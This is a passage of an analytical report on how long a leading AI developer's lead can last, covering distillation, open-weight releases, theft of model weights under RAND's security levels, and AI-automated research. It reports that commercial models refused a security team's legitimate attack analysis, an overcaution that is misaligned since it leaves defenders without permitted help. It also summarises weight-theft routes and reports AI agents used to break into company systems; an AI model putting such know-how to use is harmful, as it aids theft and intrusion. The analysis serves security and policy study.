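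Uren thinks the brief American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models. He thinks penalties on individual companies seem more promising, though they would conflict with trade policy. In June, Reuters reported that the US government had held off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid further tension.

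### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain the whole trained model, including abilities that distillers did not think to query. Recipients can study it, retrain it, remove its safeguards and distill it as much as they like, and the developer cannot stop them by banning their accounts. If a follower distills the leader's model and then publishes the resulting model, the copied skills also reach people who could never have done the distillation themselves.

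The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights varies widely. In Commey's comparison of five models, OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version. DeepSeek released R1's weights the day it announced the model, and Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run K3, so many people who can download it can't use it. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

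A leader can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop other developers from releasing theirs. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't prevent a company from publishing one it has already trained. Open releases could still become less common for other reasons. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be moving toward keeping their best models private, though Moonshot's release of K3 in July and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August suggest that any such shift was far from complete.

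### What withholding costs

A leader can stop others from distilling a model by not offering it to the public, but it then loses revenue that would pay for more research, and most cybersecurity defenders can't use the model. A limited release recovers some of the benefit. In April 2026, with early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws than in all of 2025.

Defenders outside such a program have to use whatever models they can get. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the platform's response team tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which it ran on its own machines.

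Commey models this trade-off by assuming that each group, such as skilled attackers or ordinary defenders, obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld AI model at a random time. The chance per year of obtaining one, λ, is the sum of the chances through each route: the group's own research, theft, distillation, resold access and other developers' releases. The average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years.

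Because the rates add up, closing one route reduces the combined rate only by that route's share. Suppose distillation accounts for 0.30 (an invented figure) of the attackers' combined rate of 0.95 per year. Blocking it completely would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 years to about 1.54 years (1/0.65).

Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than attackers. In the baseline, an attacker has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute after one year (e^−0.95), and a defender has a 50 percent chance (e^−0.70). If both groups found the model equally useful, releasing it would then help defenders more than attackers. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster or attackers can do much more with the model. Unskilled attackers, however, often have no substitute at all and gain the most from open release.

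A middle course is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This produces a real head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the private window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ).

At Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year, deployment takes about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited window would succeed no more than one time in nine. This again compares L with D, but treats both as uncertain.

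Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a private window for defenders in 31 percent, and permanent control in 18 percent. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for permanent control rose to 32 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. The model also takes the harm from an irreversible disaster as an input. If that harm is large enough, controlled access comes out best however quickly attackers find substitutes. That is probably the case for a leader that thinks its weights could help a follower build a lethal system, so the 44 percent figure shouldn't reassure it much.

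Commey also distinguishes three delays that people often confuse. The first is the release lag, AISI's four to seven months. The second is the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute, which may be shorter or longer. A spy agency that buys access to Claude through a reseller needn't wait for an open model, while a small criminal group may be unable to run Kimi K3 long after its release. The third is the time it then takes to attack or protect a system. An attacker must choose a target, break in and avoid detection, and a defender must test a repair and get people to install it. A leader deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long sophisticated actors take to find a substitute, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

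### Which channels a secretive leader could shut

A leader willing to give up sales and publicity could stop publishing its methods, keep its weights private and give no outsiders access to its best system. Followers would then have no outputs from that system to distill. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. This is consistent with restricted access acting as a barrier, though Anthropic can only report the attempts it notices.

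If the leader keeps its best model private, followers could still distill the best model on public sale and approach its performance. Secrecy would then protect only the leader's advantage over that model, which may be very small because the top American laboratories are usually weeks apart. To prevent followers from distilling any model near the frontier, every developer there would have to withhold its best models, which would require a government order or an agreement among competitors.

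The leader would have less control over its staff. It could limit what each person knows, but those who leave would take that knowledge with them. Followers could also still do their own research or build on other developers' open weights. The leader would keep the advantage Kokotajlo described, of learning from others while telling them nothing. But followers who could no longer query the best model would have a stronger reason to steal its weights.

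## How theft of model weights can end a lead

A thief who copies the weights of the leader's model has the model itself, with every ability the leader trained into it, as soon as the files arrive. Distilling the model takes a follower weeks or months of querying and training, and produces an imitation. The thief has to succeed only once, and the leader can't take the copy back.

### What stolen weights give

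Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, led by Sella Nevo. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of all the expensive work of developing a model. It cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The thief also needs the model's architecture, or basic design, which it may be able to work out from the weights.

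If the leader's model is aligned, a faithful copy of it is aligned too, so the theft doesn't immediately create a misaligned system. But the thief can retrain the copy, as anyone can retrain an open-weight model, or use it to speed up its own careless AI program. L, the time until a careless follower has a dangerous system, may therefore end after the theft, though probably not long after.

### What the thief still lacks

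A thief may not have enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the thief can run roughly a tenth as many copies at the same speed. This matters a great deal if the leader's advantage comes from running a huge number of AI researchers.

The thief also lacks the process that produced the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the weights from the methods and know-how behind them. A thief can use stolen weights at once, while stolen know-how helps it build successive generations of models. Know-how can be worth more. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. But know-how is useless to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. It is also harder to guard,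 since a valuable idea can leak through an overheard phone call, and the weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Finally, stealing a model doesn't give the thief the leader's next one. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that to catch up with the leader, a thief has to take the newest internal model rather than wait for a public release. If it takes a model the leader finished four months ago, it is still four months behind. It then falls further behind unless it can improve the model or steal again.

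A thief who steals model weights has the finished product and can duplicate it. Kokotajlo offers a reassuring precedent in the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. That comparison works for stolen know-how but poorly for weights, because the spies brought home information about a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium and build one.

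### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, extortion, tampering with equipment before delivery, armed break-ins, and distillation. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer.

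The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker. RAND used the ratings to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
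| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

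The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the files. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model (an invented but plausible size) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would cripple legitimate work without stopping anyone.

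They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. A developer that meets every SL5 requirement would therefore have followed the best available advice without having proved that it can resist such a state.

### How secure the developers are

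Companies don't announce their levels, so outsiders have to guess. In *Security*, a talk given after the AI 2027 scenario appeared, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3.

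Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its security. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, quotes Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attackers, but not against state programs that specifically target it. Google DeepMind has recommended about SL4 for models that have more or less replaced human AI researchers, though AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plan credible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, criticizes DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially help cause mass casualties.

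In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo later wrote that the United States would still need years to protect AI systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority attack. Building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The forum post suggests SL5 could take five years of research and development.

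The most concrete schedule for protecting weights comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the leading laboratories. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could reach it within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, lasting years and costing up to $1 billion. It concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because a company can't add these quickly. Hardware security features, for example, take chipmakers years to develop.

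Governments have mostly offered general support for AI security. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes, for example, that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for securing AI infrastructure. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from companies, government and civil society what the field most needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but deterrence is a job for governments, so this ranking does little to promote the company's business.

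A developer that reached a dangerous capability in 2027 would therefore probably have to guard it with something well short of SL5.

### Known thefts and break-ins

The weights of a leading model can leak without an elite state operation. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, said to approach GPT-4's performance, that appeared in early 2024.

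The best-documented theft involved know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer indicted in 2024, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and Ding used them to support two startups in China, one of them his own, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026).

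Ding was an insider, the kind of attacker SL3 is supposed to stop, and he copied files for about eleven months. Prosecutors did not charge him until the following year. He took no model weights, and the documents he did take could not have closed a gap immediately. But if a leading project's weights were stolen in the same way, the project might keep planning around a lead it had already lost.

Outsiders have also broken into a leading developer's systems, with AI doing much of the work. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron, hunting for flaws that OpenAI pays people to report, used Claude models to break into a forum for OpenAI's users. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they gained access to some users' ChatGPT accounts, including OpenAI employees' accounts. They did not reach any weights. The team needed less than three days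 with Claude, and one of the three said the job would have taken him two to three months alone.

None of these cases shows a state stealing a leading model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that no state has done so. RAND notes that skilled intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

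### How long a lead survives

Suppose the chance of theft is the same every month, and call it *h*. The lead gets through one month with probability 1 − *h*, and through *t* months with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ. For small *h* this is very close to

e^(−*ht*).

The table gives the chance that nobody has stolen the weights by a given time. The monthly theft rates are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

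| Monthly chance of theft | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| 5 percent | 74% | 55% | 30% |

Suppose a leader's rivals would need 24 months to catch up through their own research, and theft would end the lead at once. If the monthly risk of theft is *h*, the lead lasts (1 − e^(−24*h*))/*h* months on average, or 19 months at a 2 percent risk and 14 months at 5 percent. A leader that can't risk being wrong can't rely on the average. If it wants to be 90 percent sure of still having its lead, it can count on only about five months at 2 percent and two at 5 percent. To be that sure of outlasting a defense time of a year, it would have to get the risk below 0.9 percent a month.

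When several attackers try at once, their rates roughly add up, as the rates for the routes do in Commey's model. If three states each have a 1 percent chance per month of stealing the weights, *h* is about 3 percent.

The real rate won't be constant either, and should rise as the model becomes more valuable and attackers get better AI tools. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks and spying would speed up only slightly even if AI made research 10 to 100 times faster, because people and institutions would stay much the same. In that case a three-month lead could equal decades of ordinary progress, and with a 5 percent risk of theft each month, the weights would still have an 86 percent chance of not being stolen in that time. He wasn't especially confident, and the Hacktron break-in gives some reason for doubt, since the hacker estimated that AI made the work at least 20 times faster. AI probably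 doesn't speed up bribing an engineer or placing a spy nearly as much.

### Acting early or securing the weights

A leader whose rivals would need a long time to catch up on their own effectively has a short lead if its security is weak. This gives it a reason to act early. If it expects to need its superiority to stop a careless follower, and the risk of theft is 5 percent a month, waiting a year means a chance of about 45 percent that somebody else will have its system by the time it acts. The prospect of theft is no comfort to a leader that fears careless followers, though Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who find it reassuring because an advantage that spies can erase won't let any state dominate for long.

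Preemption is a poor remedy for theft. Destroying a rival's data center doesn't recover weights that the rival has already copied elsewhere. It also removes only that rival's share of the risk. If one state accounts for 2 of 5 percentage points of theft risk, disabling its program leaves 3, and the remaining rivals may try harder to steal the weights because they feel threatened.

A leader can lengthen its lead by improving security, without attacking anyone or risking war. Suppose its monthly risk of theft is 5 percent for the six months it takes to switch on stronger protections, and 1 percent after that. Its chance of keeping the weights secure for 24 months is then 62 percent, compared with 30 percent if the risk had stayed at 5 percent. Gray's conditions for preventive war require that other instruments be bound to fail, and a leader that hasn't tried better security can hardly claim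 that they are.

The gain depends on starting early. Without the buildings and hardware already in place, a leader can't reach SL5 in six months, and a lead of a few months may end before the work is done. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily may fall behind competitors that don't. He therefore wants the government to help develop the tools in advance, in case they are needed.

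Strong security could also lengthen the defense time. The Task Force's design disconnects the protected network from all outside networks, and RAND said that serving a model to customers at SL5 would need further research. Until someone solves that problem, securing the best model at that level may also mean withholding it from defenders.

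## Calendar time and research progress when AI does the research

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months, and people still direct most of the research. If AI systems take over the research, a developer might make as much progress in that time as now takes several years. A four-month lead would then matter much more than it does now. But if the followers speed up too, the lead could shrink to a few weeks.

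### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued from military history that short leads could be decisive. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He wrote that in a dogfight against planes 30 years older, newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. Using the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time, he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910.

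No country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals, because several great powers always stayed near the front and held one another in check. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would keep its secrets better, because a company leaks less than a whole economy and would have to keep them for only a few years. He expected investors, a parent company or a government to fund the project through those years, since AI companies already operated for long periods without a profit.

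If AI makes progress 10 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, three years would bring as much progress as 30 years did then. At 100 times the speed, 0.3 years, or about four months, would be enough. A lead of between four months and three years might therefore be decisive. Kokotajlo considered a one-year lead normal for technology projects, and he imagined spying, leaks and sales cutting it to six months midway through the transition. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they would equal only 5 to 50 years.

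### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo retracted his earlier argument about DSA, or decisive strategic advantage. He still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. But he wrote that he had been wrong to assume a project could easily keep such a lead for several years, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

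He explained the difference with a toy model in which projects discover ideas. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it discovers new ones, and it can share each idea with everyone or keep it secret.

Suppose every project hoards all its ideas, and its stock of them doubles every year. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) The leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, so the follower is one year behind. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 and the follower has 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered the ramp three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead.

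Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which the follower can also use. In Kokotajlo's image, a strong wind now pushes both cars equally. Say each project used to gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas ahead, a lead of one year. Then progress becomes ten times faster everywhere. Both projects get 900 public ideas a year, and the leader finds another 100 of its own while the follower finds 80. After a year the leader's gap has grown from 100 ideas to 120, but the leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so its lead is only about six weeks.

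The results differ because the speed-up reaches the follower later when projects hoard their ideas than when ideas are public. Under hoarding, each project speeds up through its own discoveries, so the follower has to make the leader's discoveries itself before it can go as fast. Public ideas speed up both projects at the same time.

This undoes most of the 2019 argument. If research runs ten times faster, the lead a project needs falls from 30 years to three, but if most ideas are public, an existing three-year lead also shrinks to about four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century. He wrote in a reply to a reader that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely any one project is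 to dominate.

He didn't abandon the idea of a dominant project altogether. He thought a corporation that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, but couldn't tell whether that would help a leader enough.

Another reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The answer matters a good deal for preemption, because a leader needs time if it plans to wait for defenses but superior ability if it plans to use force. In the public-ideas example, the leader has lost nearly all of its lead in time, while its advantage in ability is slightly larger than before. The example doesn't settle whether a large research lead would be decisive.

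Today's leading laboratories fall somewhere between the two examples, because they keep many of their methods secret but distillation and open-weight models still help followers advance.

### When the leader automates research first

A leader might also automate its research before anyone else. Suppose it is four months ahead when its AI takes over most of the research and makes progress five times as fast. The follower still needs four months at the old pace to build an AI that can do the same. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 4 × 5 = 20 months at the old pace. Its research lead has grown from four months to 20, while its calendar lead is still four months.

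The size of the research lead depends heavily on the leader's new pace. At 1.5 times the old pace, the same four months yield a research lead of only six months, and at ten times the old pace, 40 months. Even the roughly seven weeks that separated OpenAI from Anthropic in April 2026 would become eight months of progress at five times the old pace.

How quickly the follower could make up 20 months depends on its own pace. It would need four months to catch up with a leader that had stopped if it also reached five times the old pace, and the full 20 if it never automated its research. A follower with fewer chips might reach only three times the old pace, and would then fall further behind a leader that kept going. Six months after automating, it would be 32 old-pace months behind, and the calendar lead would have grown from four months to more than six.

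All of this assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's AI, whether by buying access to it or by stealing its weights.

### When a gap compounds

A steady fivefold pace is a simplification. The pace might keep rising, because an AI that does AI research can create successors that are better at it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether this could happen with a fixed stock of chips, counting all gains from better algorithms, training methods and data. They called such runaway progress a software intelligence explosion.

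*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better software feeds back into research. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research work, as if there were more AI researchers, while capability gains let AI take on research tasks that only people could do before.

Diminishing returns work against this feedback. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can still accelerate if the amount of work done in a given time grows fast enough.

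Eth and Davidson therefore compare two growth rates. Let r be the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. With r at 2, for example, researchers get two doublings of efficiency for every doubling of their total effort. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Doubling efficiency again takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, and twice as many AI researchers share it, so each doubling takes

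2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they slow down.

The table applies this formula to a leader and a follower that both hoard everything. It assumes that they have equal numbers of chips, that the first doubling takes six months, and that the follower automates its research four months after the leader.

| r | Length of the first three doublings | Leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's, when the follower automates | The same multiple a year later |
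|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The calendar lead is four months in every row. With r at 2, the leader's advantage more than doubles in a year. With r at 0.5, most of the advantage disappears, even though the follower stays four months behind. A gap in AI ability therefore compounds only when r is above 1.

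Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because software seemed to be improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. But researchers also use chips for experiments, so headcount is an incomplete measure of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips all to be tripling each year, which puts r at about 1.

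Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. If three years of progress happen in one, the average pace is three times today's, so a four-month lead amounts to a year of progress at today's pace.

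Limited computing power is the most obvious constraint on how fast AI could do research. A growing population of AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for its experiments, and training each new model can take months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the constraint would weaken as progress continued.

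That reply is weaker if the best algorithms need large amounts of computing power to outperform others. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that past algorithmic progress had mostly benefited very large training runs. In the extreme case, progress stops when better algorithms need more chips than are available, and resumes only when more chips arrive. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because their supply of chips was growing, in which case they might find other kinds if it stopped growing.

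AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by about half, and further savings on that step barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall when the step AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

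If the supply of chips mainly limits the pace of AI research, the developer with the most chips gains the most from automating that research. Export controls would then help preserve an American lead more than they do while people still do much of the research.

### Evidence from 2026

Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development rose very quickly in 2026. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to an index Anthropic published in September (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Outsiders can't easily check the index's ratings, because Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

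OpenAI's figures rose just as steeply. In July it said the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the typical researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures show how much AI the companies use. They don't show how much faster the research goes, and estimates of that disagree:

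- In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April, staff credited AI with making them about four times as productive.
- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, started from Anthropic's statement that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.
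- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 1.55, with low confidence. Its author thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The survey figure is probably the least reliable of the three. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these. It adds that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it, a possibility METR thinks Anthropic's argument missed.

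A large gain in productivity per researcher would speed up progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also wait for experiments to run. In early 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Epoch's index gives limited support to this judgment. Its best score rose at an ordinary rate of 13 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026, but that period ended before most of the growth in OpenAI's spending.

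Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. With r at 1, the acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, a compounded gain of roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, the compounded gain is only about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

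The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on some uncertain inputs. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that it grows tenfold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. With Redwood's figure of 1.55 instead of the staff's 4, however, the gain is less than 3 percent per point, below both thresholds. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore seems unlikely to have begun by mid-2026. But all of these gains are averages since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

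In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Other experts are divided too, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a July 2025 workshop. The report still considers automated research a possible source of "major strategic surprise" and recommends preparing for it now.

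Automation currently adds little to anyone's research lead. At Redwood's figure of a 1.55-fold pace, a four-month calendar lead would equal at most about six months of progress at the old pace, and less to the extent that followers use similar AI. A leader that planned on a fivefold pace would be relying on a speedup that no developer has shown.

### Whether defenses speed up as well

The lead L and the defense time D are both measured in calendar time. In the example of the leader that automates first, the leader has a research lead of 20 months, but the follower arrives after four months, so L is too short to cover a defense time of two years. The extra research helps only if it shortens D.

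Faster AI research shortens only the research part of D, the time needed to develop and deploy a defense. Suppose a defense takes six months to invent and 18 months to install across society. AI that works five times as fast cuts the invention to about five weeks, and D falls from 24 months to just over 19. No increase in research speed could bring D below 18 months. If the calendar lead, L, is four months, the period of exposure, D − L, falls from 20 months to about 15.

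If most ideas are public, faster progress can lengthen the exposure. Before progress became ten times faster everywhere, the leader with a one-year lead and a two-year defense would have been exposed for 12 months. After the speed-up, the lead is six weeks, but the defense still takes more than 18 months because people install things no faster, so the exposure lasts about 17 months.

The share of D that is research varies widely. Alignment may be nearly all research, at least for the leader's own systems. Other defenses involve factories, buildings or legislation, and the physical limits on those will apply however capable the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues expect laws, regulators and infrastructure to lag behind a rapid acceleration. They also expect sudden jumps in ability to leave less time to put safeguards in place.

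AI also will not speed up all research equally. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking fits that description well, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. Many software repairs are also easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a powerful AI is aligned, since a misaligned system might behave well in every test. Automated research could therefore produce dangerous abilities well before the means of controlling them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says nobody knows yet whether defensive abilities and safety research would keep pace with dangerous abilities.

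A leader can influence this by choosing what its AI works on. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of its research computing overall and about 12 percent of the computing for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips. A leader that wanted its automated researchers to shorten D could raise those shares considerably, though its own models would then improve more slowly.

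## How long a leader can slow down before it is caught

A leader can use its lead to slow down and check its own AI, build defenses or negotiate. But its followers keep working, so it needs to know how long it can go slowly before one of them catches up.

### Ways to spend a lead

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists several ways the US government could slow American companies without waiting for a deal with China. One is a temporary pause on improving models, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Under a looser rule, they would use at least 70 percent of it to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would have to publish nearly all the safety research, so a company that passed off ordinary research as safety research would be giving the results to its competitors.

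Another rule would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The public would then usually get a model before the company started using it to build its successors. The group prefers a rule that caps the risk itself, perhaps at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. This rule needs more preparation than the others, and a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked.

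A slowdown also gives companies time to secure their model weights, which the AI Futures Project thinks could leave America with a larger lead later.

The AI Futures Project thinks that America could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A commenter on the group's blog objects that writing a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, not counting any lawsuits. If that is right, a government that waits for clear danger before drafting its rules could use up the whole lead writing them. But the group believes that the government could impose a simple pause with little setup time.

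### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its calendar lead

Gan's model explains the one-year estimate. Let G be the capability gap. Each month the follower gains an amount *a* from its own research and closes a share δ of the gap through diffusion, so its total speed is *a* + δG.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −*a* − δG.

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after *t* months is

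G(*t*) = (G₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

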